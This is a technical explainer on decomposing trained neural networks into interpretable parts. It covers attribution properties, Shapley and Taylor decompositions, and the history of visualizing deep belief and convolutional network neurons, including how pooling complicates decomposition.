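# Decomposing deep networks into interpretable parts, and why pooling makes convolutional networks harder to decompose

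## What it means to decompose a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into one or more output numbers, such as a score for "boat". A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network can work very well without anyone knowing how. Decomposing it means rewriting it, or one of its outputs, as a combination of simpler parts that a person can study separately.

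*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails the test, the fault may lie in the hypothesis or in the choice of parts. One practical reason to reverse engineer a classifier is that accuracy figures alone don't show whether it scores well by exploiting an accidental pattern in its data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that might predict disease from a watermark on the X-ray.

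### The building blocks

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The output is the neuron's activation. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Training sets the weights and the bias. A layer is a set of neurons at the same depth, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

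Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which have fewer weights than fully connected layers. In a convolution, one small grid of weights (the filter, or kernel) slides across the image, and at every position the layer computes a weighted sum of the values beneath the filter. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) works through the example of a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image. The filter fits in four positions, so the output is a 2×2 grid. The same operation can be written as a matrix with 4 rows and 16 columns, where each row contains the same nine filter weights and seven zeros.

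A pooling layer shrinks the grid that a convolution produces by reducing each window of neighbouring activations to a single number. Average pooling takes the mean, and max-pooling keeps the largest value. For a window containing 1, 5, 2 and 4, average pooling gives 3 and max-pooling gives 5. The mean is another weighted sum, here with every weight equal to 1/4, but the maximum is not a weighted sum with fixed weights, which makes max-pooling harder to decompose.

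### The case where decomposition is easy

Take a linear model with three inputs:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 3.$$

For the input x = (3, 2, 4) the three products are 6, −2 and 2, and with the bias of 3 the output is 9. We can read the decomposition directly from the formula, because input i contributes $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* names this transparency as one of the main reasons linear models remain so widespread in the sciences.

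A contribution is different from a weight. The weight gives the effect of a small change in the input, while the contribution gives the input's share of the current output. In this example, the second input's weight is twice as large in magnitude as the third's, but their contributions are the same size (−2 and 2) because the third input has the larger value. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this distinction with a car detector, where one can ask what would make an image more or less a car, or what makes it a car.

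The other detail is the bias, which belongs to no input. For the linear case, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) divides it equally, so that each of V inputs receives b/V on top of its own term. Here that gives contributions of 7, −1 and 3, which add up to 9. This convention is sensible, but one could equally well report the bias of 3 separately, so even the easiest case involves one decision that the model does not determine.

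### Four things one can take apart

A deep network stacks many such sums with ReLUs between them, so its output can't be read directly as a list of terms $w_i x_i$. Researchers have responded by decomposing different objects, and mixing these up causes much confusion.

One way to decompose a network is into single neurons, by finding what each one responds to. The usual procedure, activation maximization, searches for a preferred input, one that makes the chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible under some constraint. For a neuron that encodes a class, Montavon and colleagues write the search as maximising $\log p(\text{class} \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, where the second term penalises inputs far from zero. On image classifiers, this simple version yields mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour. The resulting decomposition is a set of neurons, each with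 its own picture, and doesn't depend on any particular photograph.

One can instead decompose a single prediction. The network has given a particular photograph some score for "boat", and the aim is to divide that score among the pixels. The pixels' contributions, drawn as an image, form a heat map. The 2017 tutorial explicitly aims for this kind of functional understanding, which characterises what the model does with its inputs without claiming to have found the mechanism inside.

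One can also try to rewrite the whole input-output function, for every input at once. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use a classical form for this,

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots,$$

with a constant, then functions of one input (main effects), then functions of two inputs (interactions), and so on upwards. The parts are now functions rather than numbers.

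Finally, some methods decompose the weights themselves, because the parameters and nonlinearities carry out the computation, whereas activations are its intermediate results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats all the parameters of a network as one long vector and looks for component vectors that sum to it, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any given input. It applies this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The earlier *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also required the components to sum to the original vector.

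For the linear model, decomposing any of these four objects gives almost the same result. The terms $w_i x_i$ split a single prediction into parts, and because this works for every x, they also decompose the function. Each term uses only one weight, so the same split divides the weight vector into individual weights. The preferred input of a given length points in the direction of the weight vector, (2, −1, 0.5). Nonlinearities make the four results differ, so a good decomposition of one object may reveal little about the others.

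### Conservation and positivity

Dividing up a single prediction is the most explicitly defined kind of decomposition. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) considers a function f that is never negative, where f(x) = 0 means that the object is absent from the image and a larger value means more of it, or more certainty about it. The paper assigns each pixel p a relevance $R_p(x)$ and then defines three properties.

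- A heat map is *conservative* if, for every image x, the relevances add up to the output: $f(x) = \sum_p R_p(x)$.
- It is *positive* if no relevance is ever below zero: $R_p(x) \ge 0$ for every x and every p.
- It is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive.

When f(x) = 0, a consistent heat map is empty, because non-negative relevances that sum to zero must all be zero. Conservation alone would also permit large positive and negative relevances that cancel out, and non-negativity alone would not require the relevances to sum to zero.

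The 2015 paper states that positivity assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence, so no pixel can count against the object. The three-input example shows what this assumption excludes. With a ReLU after the sum, the function is never negative, and its output at x = (3, 2, 4) is still 9. Four conservative ways of dividing the 9 follow.

| Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
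| own term plus a third of the bias | 7 | −1 | 3 | no |
| in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | yes |
| evenly over all inputs | 3 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| everything to the first input | 9 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The division that most people would call right is the only one that fails, because the second input lowers the output and a rule that doesn't allow negative values cannot express this. At x = (0, 5, 0), the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs zero, so a consistent heat map is blank, even though the large second input is what keeps the output at zero.

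Bach and colleagues used the proportional rule in the second row as a cautionary example. The rule satisfies conservation, but it gives every input the same sign as the output. This implies that all the evidence points one way, which they call unrealistic for many classification problems. They conclude that conservation does not guarantee a unique or meaningful answer.

Adding positivity does not fix this, as Montavon and colleagues show with the rules in the last two rows, written for an image of d pixels. One sets $R_p(x) = f(x)/d$ for every pixel, which produces a uniformly tinted square. The other gives f(x) to the first pixel, in the corner of the image, and zero to the rest. Both are consistent for every image and every network, and neither uses anything from the network except its final output. Montavon and colleagues respond that one cannot list in advance all the properties a meaningful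 heat map should have. The choice of algorithm has to supply what the definitions leave open, and the definitions serve as a check on the algorithm. That approach is reasonable, but it means that showing a method conserves the output provides almost no evidence that its heat maps are right. The case for a method has to rest on how it divides the output.

### Why a product has no natural split

Even a better list of requirements may not single out the correct way to divide a network. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is enough to show why.

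The product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has no additive split that holds for all inputs. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1) + h(x_2)$ held everywhere. Then $f(1,1) + f(0,0)$ would equal $f(1,0) + f(0,1)$, because both sums equal $g(0) + g(1) + h(0) + h(1)$. But the first sum is 1 and the second is 0.

At a single point, however, the output can be split between the inputs in too many ways. Suppose we move from (0, 0) to x = (1, 1), where the output is 1. If we switch on the first input, nothing changes. Switching on the second then raises the output to 1, so the second input seems to deserve all the credit. In the opposite order, the first input gets it. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages over all the orders and gives each input 1/2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this same function to show how much the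 split depends on the starting point. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrating the gradient along the straight line to (1, 1) also gives (1/2, 1/2). With (1, 0) as the reference, the same method gives (0, 1), since only the second input has changed. Both results are correct, because each explains the same prediction relative to a different reference.

The even split looks fair at (1, 1), but less so elsewhere. At (100, 0.01), the product is still 1, and with a reference of (0, 0) the Shapley value still assigns half to each input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a non-additive case with d features in which each receives f(x)/d whatever its own value, so all the features again get equal attributions. The uniqueness of the Shapley value doesn't justify this result, because it depends on several axioms applying together. The same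 paper points out that dropping any one of the three axioms it considers allows other rules.

When inputs interact, an input's contribution is also a less reliable guide to how changing that input would affect the output. *Shapley Sets* (2023) takes $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with independent inputs of mean zero. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 3 and each input receives a Shapley value of 1, although a change in $x_2$ or $x_3$ moves the output twice as far as the same change in $x_1$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result about methods whose contributions add up to the output minus its average over some reference inputs, and which treat each input separately whenever the model is purely additive. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, though not for linear models, using these contributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output can be no better than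 random guessing. A positive contribution does not imply that it would, and an input with a contribution of zero may still affect the output nearby. These results describe the worst case over a class of models, so a method may still do well on a particular network, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

One option is to credit a product to its inputs as a group instead of splitting it between them. For $y = x_1x_2 + x_3$, *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) credits the value of $x_1x_2$ to the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the value of $x_3$ to $x_3$ alone. This seems clearly better for small formulas, but in a deep image network, where a great many pixels interact, the groups could grow until they are no easier to understand than the image.

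Keeping interactions as separate parts does not quite settle matters either, because the boundary between an interaction and the main effects can move. For any constants α and β,

$$x_1x_2 = -\alpha\beta + \beta x_1 + \alpha x_2 + (x_1 - \alpha)(x_2 - \beta).$$

With α = β = 0 the function is pure interaction. With α = β = 1 it is written as $-1 + x_1 + x_2 + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$, and both inputs have main effects. Lengerich and colleagues give a more surprising example with inputs that are either 0 or 1. AND and OR contain the same interaction once the main effects are removed, "exactly one of the two is on", but with opposite signs. They resolve the ambiguity by moving as much as possible into the lower-order parts, averaged over the data. The resulting decomposition is unique for any non-degenerate distribution, but it depends on that distribution, so the same network has different main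 effects on different data.

### What to ask of a decomposition

A decomposition is exact if its parts together reproduce the output, as the linear terms and the bias do. Many other decompositions leave a remainder, such as those that stop a Taylor expansion after its first-order terms, and the size of that remainder matters. Sharkey and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million learned directions. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A method can always be made exact by adding a part that holds the remainder, but the reader then needs to know how much that part contains.

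A decomposition that is accurate near one input can be misleading for others. In the rewriting of $x_1x_2$ with α = β = 1, the last term, $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$, is almost zero close to (1, 1), so the function behaves like $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. At (3, 3), that sum gives 5, but the function gives 9. Similarly, a heat map describes a network's behavior on one image, and a collection of heat maps does not necessarily explain the whole network.

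Is it unique, and if so, given what? Sarpong and Commey argue that every method for dividing a prediction rests on choices such as the reference input, the path from it, or the rule for passing a quantity back through the layers, and that authors should report these choices along with the heat map. The weights are no exception. The 2×2 identity matrix is the sum of two simple matrices with a single 1 on the diagonal. It is also the sum of

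$$\tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and nothing in the matrix favours one pair over the other. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add further demands, among them that the network still works when they remove the components an input does not need, in any combination.

The hardest thing to check is whether the parts themselves are understandable, and mathematics is little help. Neurons are the obvious parts of a network, but Sharkey and colleagues list a series of findings that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) extends this criticism to individual parameters and to attention heads, the units of a language model that move information between words. A more exact decomposition can even be harder to understand. Enlarging a dictionary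 of learned directions reduces the reconstruction error, but in the limit every input gets its own direction, and the dictionary amounts to a list of the data.

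## Pictures of what deep belief networks learned, 2006 to 2010

We can draw a neuron in the first layer of an image network by displaying its weights as an image, since it has one weight per pixel. That image is also the input that activates the neuron most, up to scale. A neuron in a higher layer has weights on other neurons, so it isn't obvious what to display. This problem became pressing in 2006, when a new training method made networks with several hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) practical. The resulting networks, called deep belief networks, could generate images as well as classify them, which gave researchers a first way to look at the upper layers.

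### A network that can draw

A deep belief network is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer. Every visible neuron connects to every hidden neuron, and neurons in the same layer do not connect to each other. In the simplest version each neuron is either on (1) or off (0), and the machine assigns a probability to every joint state of the visible neurons v and hidden neurons h:

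$$P(v,h) = \frac{e^{-E(v,h)}}{Z}, \qquad E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij} h_j - \sum_j b_j h_j - \sum_i c_i v_i.$$

Here W contains the weights, b and c are biases, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since there are no connections within a layer, fixing one layer makes the neurons of the other independent:

$$P(h_j = 1 \mid v) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i v_i W_{ij}\Big), \qquad P(v_i = 1 \mid h) = \sigma\Big(c_i + \sum_j W_{ij} h_j\Big),$$

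where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The same weights appear in both formulas, so a filter that detects a pattern also generates it. If a hidden neuron connects to two pixels with weights 2 and −1 and there are no biases, switching it on turns on the first pixel with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.27. Gibbs sampling updates the two layers in turn many times and eventually produces images from the machine's own distribution. Training raises a weight according to how often its two neurons are on together when real data fill the visible layer, and lowers it according to how often they are on together when the machine runs freely. Free running takes many steps to settle, so in practice training stops it after a few, an approximation called contrastive divergence.

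Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, showed how to stack these machines. They trained one, froze its weights, and used its hidden layer's activations as the data for the next. In the finished network, signals pass both ways between the top two layers, while the layers below turn the state of the top into an image in one downward pass. A slower fine-tuning stage then lets the upward and downward weights of the lower layers differ. Their network for handwritten digits had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, with ten label neurons attached to the top. It misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.4% for the best support vector machine (a standard non-neural classifier) and about 1.5% for the best conventionally trained networks with no built-in knowledge of image geometry.

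Hinton and colleagues generated images from the network by holding one label neuron on, running Gibbs sampling in the top two layers, and passing the result down to the pixels. With 1,000 iterations between samples, this produced a row of different handwritten examples for each digit. In another experiment, they started from random pixels and generated an image every 20 iterations to show how the state of the top layers changed. These images are good evidence that the model as a whole has learned what a digit such as 4 looks like, but all the neurons produce them together, so they don't show what any one of the 2,000 top neurons contributes.

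### Neurons that compute quadratic functions

In the same year, Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied a case where one can analyse a single nonlinear neuron almost completely. The neuron's output is a quadratic function of its inputs,

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x + f^\top x + c,$$

where the symmetric matrix H has an entry for each pair of inputs, f contains ordinary weights, and c is a constant. Their examples came from a model of complex cells. These are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain orientation wherever exactly the light and dark bars fall. The model learned its functions from 16×16 patches cut from natural images by a moving window, under the requirement that the outputs change as slowly as possible over time.

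An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only stretches, so that Hv = μv for some number μ, the eigenvalue. Writing the function in terms of the eigenvectors of length 1 gives

$$g(x) = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{2}(v_i^\top x)^2 + f^\top x + c.$$

This is an exact decomposition, valid for every input. It is also a small two-layer network, in which each first-layer neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output neuron adds up the squares. Positive eigenvalues excite the output neuron and negative ones inhibit it. For the product of two inputs, the formula becomes

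$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

So although we can't split a product into a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$, we can split it if we let the parts depend on combinations of the inputs. The same algebra applies to bilinear layers, which multiply pairs of weighted sums.

However, the split is often not unique, just as the identity matrix can be split in more than one way. Berkes and Wiskott show that, after suitable scaling, the excitatory first-layer neurons can be rotated among themselves, and so can the inhibitory ones, without changing the output. When they applied random rotations to one of their networks, the filters lost much of their structure, but the orientation and spacing of the stripes were still visible.

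Berkes and Wiskott also calculated each neuron's preferred input among all inputs of a fixed length r. The preferred input points along f when r is very small, because the linear term dominates, and along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue when r is very large. In between, it generally has the form $x = (\lambda I - H)^{-1} f$, where I is the identity matrix and λ is larger than every eigenvalue of H. The length of x shrinks steadily as λ grows, so a simple search finds the one λ that gives length r. They set r to the average length of the training inputs. Almost all the preferred inputs looked like Gabor wavelets, which are patches of stripes that fade towards the edge.

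A single picture leaves out a lot, so they also looked for the changes to the preferred input that reduce the response least while keeping the input's length fixed. For one neuron, shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle left 99.6% of the maximum response, but changing their orientation brought the response below 80% after a 55-degree movement along the sphere of equal-length inputs. They warn that the preferred input may hardly ever occur, in which case other inputs drive the neuron more often and may characterise it better.

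### Drawing a second-layer neuron as a sum of filters

The neurons of a deep belief network are not quadratic, so the eigenvector formula doesn't apply to them directly. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, used a much simpler method. They trained two layers on 14×14 patches of natural images, with an added penalty that kept each hidden neuron's average activation low. The 400 first-layer neurons became edge detectors. To draw second-layer neuron j, they added up the first-layer filters $W_k$, each multiplied by the weight $u_{jk}$ that connects it to the neuron:

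$$\text{picture}_j = \sum_k u_{jk} W_k.$$

After training, most of these weights were close to zero, so a few edge filters dominated each picture. In some pictures the edges lined up into a longer contour, and in others they met at a corner or a junction.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons really responded to corners. They used images of two lines meeting at an angle, which the neuroscientists Ito and Komatsu had shown to macaques while recording from V2, the second area of the visual cortex. In the sparse network, 17% of the second-layer neurons responded most strongly to an angle between 60 and 120 degrees, close to the 22% in the macaque recordings. Without the sparsity penalty, only 2% did. These measurements are stronger evidence than the pictures because they include the network's nonlinearities. They also partly support the pictures, since for the four neurons that Lee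 and colleagues display in detail, the response peaked when the lines of the test image matched the strongest filters in the sum.

### Three techniques on the same neurons

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to know whether weighted sums of filters and other visualization methods give similar pictures of what a neuron responds to. They trained a deep belief network and a stacked denoising auto-encoder, in which each layer learns to restore a corrupted copy of its input. Both had three hidden layers. The datasets were 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels and 100,000 natural image patches of 12×12 pixels.

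Their first technique was activation maximization. For neuron i in layer j, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x),$$

where θ stands for the trained weights and biases, which stay fixed, and $h_{ij}$ is the neuron's total input before the sigmoid. The norm constraint, $\lVert x \rVert = \rho$, is essential. Without it, one could raise the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron forever by making the image brighter.

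Above the first layer, no formula gives the image that activates a neuron most, so Erhan and colleagues searched for it step by step. They started with random pixels, computed the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel, moved the image a little way along that gradient, and rescaled it to the average norm of the training images. They repeated this until the activation stopped rising. They could instead have shown the training images that activate the neuron most, but then they would have had to decide how many to show, and it is hard to tell which part of each image matters or what the images have in common.

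The second technique, sampling, uses the deep belief network to generate images. It holds a single neuron on, runs Gibbs sampling between that neuron's layer and the one below, passes the samples down to the pixels, and averages them. It doesn't work on auto-encoders, which have no such sampling procedure. The third technique is the linear combination of filters from Lee and colleagues. Here the researchers kept the 100 most strongly connected filters for each neuron, a number they chose by eye.

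Activation maximization produced increasingly complex pictures at higher layers. After training on digits, some third-layer neurons produced shapes resembling digits. After training on natural images, the deep belief network had edges and gratings in its second layer, and the auto-encoder had corner detectors in its second and third layers. The deep belief network's first-layer filters for natural images looked poor, and Erhan and colleagues remark that they might have dismissed the model if they had looked only at those filters.

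Erhan and colleagues ran each search from nine random starting images. Most runs ended at roughly the same picture with a similar activation. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer neuron is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. They also fed the preferred inputs back into the network and found that each one mostly activated its own neuron. They suggested that the activation of these neurons might have just one dominant peak. Later work weakens that inference. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of these methods, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report that searches from different random images often converge on similar pictures even though neurons can respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image. On 20×20 patches, Erhan and colleagues also found that the search no longer settled on a single answer. The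 sampled images fell into many different groups, and their average became meaningless.

The researchers compared sampling, activation maximization and linear combination on the second layer of the deep belief network. The pictures shared some features but were clearly different in kind. For digits, the sampling averages looked like whole digits, or two digits on top of each other. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns that looked more like parts of an image, and the linear combination seemed to recover only portions of those patterns. The researchers compared the pictures by eye because they had no objective measure.

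Bayes' rule explains much of the difference between sampling and activation maximization:

$$p(h_{ij}=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)\,p(h_{ij}=1)}{p(x)}.$$

Sampling draws images from $p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)$, whereas activation maximization approximately maximizes $p(h_{ij}=1 \mid x)$, which is proportional to $p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)/p(x)$. If the images that go with an active neuron were all nearly identical, both techniques would return that image. Usually they vary, and the samples also include what other neurons tend to add to the same image. Activation maximization avoids this, but because of the division by $p(x)$, it doesn't penalize improbable images, a problem Berkes and Wiskott had warned about.

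### What the linear combination leaves out

Of the three techniques, only the linear combination decomposes a neuron into parts that add up. It gives each lower filter a definite share, and it would be exact if the neurons were linear. Activation maximization gives each neuron a picture, but no rule combines the pictures to recover the network's output, or even one neuron's response. A sampling average describes the images that accompany an active neuron but doesn't divide the neuron into parts.

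A weighted sum of first-layer filters can badly misrepresent a nonlinear second-layer neuron. Suppose the neuron adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons with opposite filters, 1 and −1. It computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, so it responds to any large input, positive or negative. But the weighted sum of the filters is 1 − 1 = 0, a blank picture. Activation maximization does better, although each run finds only x = ρ or x = −ρ, depending on where it starts. Similar behaviour occurs in the two model complex cells that Berkes and Wiskott examine most closely. The cells' linear terms look unstructured and contribute little, because nearly all of the response comes from the quadratic term.

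Erhan and colleagues work out the relation for a second-layer neuron with weights u on sigmoid neurons, $h = u^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where each row of W is now one first-layer filter. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = u^\top D\, W,$$

where D is a diagonal matrix with an entry σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) for each first-layer neuron and z is that neuron's total input. Keeping every filter, the linear combination is $u^\top W$, the same expression without D. An entry of D is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.007 at z = 5 or z = −5, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. If all the first-layer neurons are in their middle range, D multiplies every filter by about the same number and the two pictures agree. Sparse training works against this condition, since it keeps most neurons close to off most of the time.

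The linear combination omits more as depth increases. For a third-layer neuron with weights t, the gradient is $t^\top D_2 U D_1 W$, where U holds all the second-layer weights, while the linear combination gives $t^\top U W$. That product is a single row of pixel weights, so the picture of a neuron at any depth shows only the linear filter that would remain without the nonlinearities. A deep network without nonlinearities can't compute anything that a one-layer network can't. Keeping only the strongest connections adds a further error at each layer, because many weak connections can matter together. Restoring the D matrices would still not give a general description of the neuron, because their entries depend on the image x and the correct weights for one image can be wrong for another.

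### Pooling in a network that has to generate images

Earlier deep belief networks worked on small images. They had to learn a separate edge detector for every position, which is impractical for images of, say, 200×200 pixels. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) therefore shared each filter across all positions, as a convolutional network does, and added pooling between the layers. Ordinary max-pooling didn't work for generating images, because the maximum of a window doesn't determine the values it came from.

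Their replacement, probabilistic max-pooling, makes the pooling step part of the probability model. It divides the neurons that a filter produces into small blocks, for instance 2×2, and attaches one pooling neuron to each block. At most one neuron in a block may be on, and the pooling neuron is on exactly when one of them is. A 2×2 block thus has only five possible states: one for each neuron being on, and one for all of them being off. If neuron k receives the total input $I_k$ from the image, then

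$$P(h_k = 1 \mid v) = \frac{e^{I_k}}{1 + \sum_l e^{I_l}}, \qquad P(\text{all off} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_l e^{I_l}}.$$

For inputs of 1, 5, 2 and 4, the neuron with input 5 turns on with probability 0.69 and the one with input 4 with probability 0.25. The pooling neuron is on with probability above 0.99. The neuron with the largest input is usually the one that turns on, much as ordinary max-pooling selects the largest input, but the model also assigns a probability to every other outcome.

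The layer above can now send a signal down. Its input to the pooling neuron is added to every $I_k$ in the block, which makes it more likely that some neuron comes on, but which one still depends on the input from below. If the image gives all four neurons an input of −3, the block is active with probability 0.17, and a signal of +3 from above raises this to 0.80.

Lee and colleagues tested this by blacking out the left half of photographs of faces. After a single upward pass, the second layer hardly responded on the blacked-out side. When they let signals travel in both directions, the third layer's response to the visible half activated second-layer neurons on the missing side, and the reconstructions filled in part of the face.

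When Lee and colleagues trained the network on natural scenes, its first layer contained edge filters, and many second-layer neurons responded to contours, corners and surface boundaries. They then kept that first layer and trained two more on unlabelled photographs of a single category, such as faces or cars. The second layer's pictures resembled parts of the objects, and the third layer's resembled larger arrangements of those parts. These well-known pictures are again weighted sums of lower filters, with the omissions described above, so it is useful that they also measured how well individual neurons distinguish faces, motorbikes and cars. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average score for faces rose from 0.39 in the first layer to 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third. For cars, it rose from 0.43 to 0.72 and 0.87. Training each network's upper layers on only one category probably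 raised these scores, but a network trained on a mixture of four categories also had more selective neurons in its higher layers.

### Preferred inputs in later convolutional networks

Erhan and colleagues had expected that convolutional networks would make good pictures possible for large images. For classifiers trained on photographs, plain activation maximization mostly failed. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe the typical results as extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and copies of a motif with no overall structure. Such images can activate a neuron very strongly while looking like noise to a person. Their remedy was to alternate between two steps, one along the gradient and one that makes the image more natural:

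$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, η is the step size, and r might shrink all pixel values slightly or blur the image. The pictures became much easier to recognise.

Yosinski and colleagues also watched the network's activations on live video. One set of neurons in the fifth convolutional layer, all sharing one filter, responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although none of the 1,000 training classes was "face". Another set responded most strongly to dog faces, but also to flowers. The nine training images that activated this set most contained no flowers, but the synthetic images generated to activate it strongly did partly reflect its response to flowers.

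In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues judged that blurring and similar corrections improved only the local appearance of the pictures. A preferred input for "bell pepper" might contain scattered pieces of pepper rather than a whole one. This could mean that the classifier had learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or it could be a side effect of adjusting pixels one by one. The most realistic pictures came from using a separate generator network G, trained to turn a short code z into a natural-looking image. The search then adjusts the code rather than the pixels to maximise the activation a(G(z)). The generator supplies knowledge of which images are probable, which a deep belief network has built in but a classifier lacks. However, a whole, well-formed pepper may owe its shape to the generator, so we can't tell from the picture alone whether the classifier learned that shape.

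## Taylor decomposition of a whole network

A Taylor decomposition, unlike a preferred input, explains the score of one photograph, using calculus to divide that score among the pixels. It treats the whole network as a single function f, ignoring the layers, and approximates f near a reference image by a weighted sum of the pixels.

### Expanding around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates f(x) from a nearby point x̃. It takes the value at x̃ and adds, for every pixel, the slope at x̃ multiplied by the change in that pixel:

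$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde x}(x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon.$$

A root point is an input where the function is zero. If x̃ is a root point, the first term disappears and the contribution of pixel p is

$$R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde x}(x_p - \tilde x_p).$$

The remainder ε holds all terms of second order and above. Most of them multiply the changes in several pixels together, and Montavon and colleagues leave them out in their 2015 paper because they are hard to divide among single pixels. Keeping them turns the decomposition into a polynomial. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the size of the remainder depends on the root. At the root (0, 1) the slopes are (1, 0), so the contributions are (1, 0) and there is no remainder. At the root (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so both contributions are zero and the remainder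 is the entire output.

The meaning of a root depends on the output. Bach and colleagues consider a classifier with positive scores for "present" and negative scores for "absent", so a root is a point of maximal uncertainty, and a pixel's contribution is its share in moving the score away from that point. In the 2015 paper, a root is an image without the object. Its example is a photograph of a building and a copy in which only the building is blurred. The sky and the trees are the same in both images, so they receive no contribution. The definition does not require a root to look like this, although such a root is appealing.

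### From wage gaps to pixels

In 1973, the economist Ronald Oaxaca used a similar decomposition to study wage discrimination. Suppose members of group M have 12 years of schooling on average and earn 2 units per year of schooling, while members of group F have 10 years and earn 1.5 units per year. The average wages are then 24 and 15. Oaxaca's method splits the gap of 9 into a part due to different characteristics, 2 × (12 − 10) = 4, and a part due to different pay for the same characteristics, (2 − 1.5) × 10 = 5. With several characteristics, the first part is a sum of slopes multiplied by differences from a reference, like the contributions above.

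The split also depends on the reference. Valuing the two extra years at group F's rate gives 3 and 6 instead of 4 and 5, and economists have no general way to choose between the two answers.

Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion and used this to extend it to nonlinear models. For these models, unlike linear ones, the expansion leaves a remainder.

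In the same year, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied a first-order expansion to an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They expanded the class score at the photograph $I_0$ itself rather than at a root:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}.$$

To rank pixels by influence, they drew the absolute value of w at each pixel, taking the largest value across the three colour channels. The 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues describes this method as multiplying the gradient by the image, but the published formula for the maps contains only the gradient.

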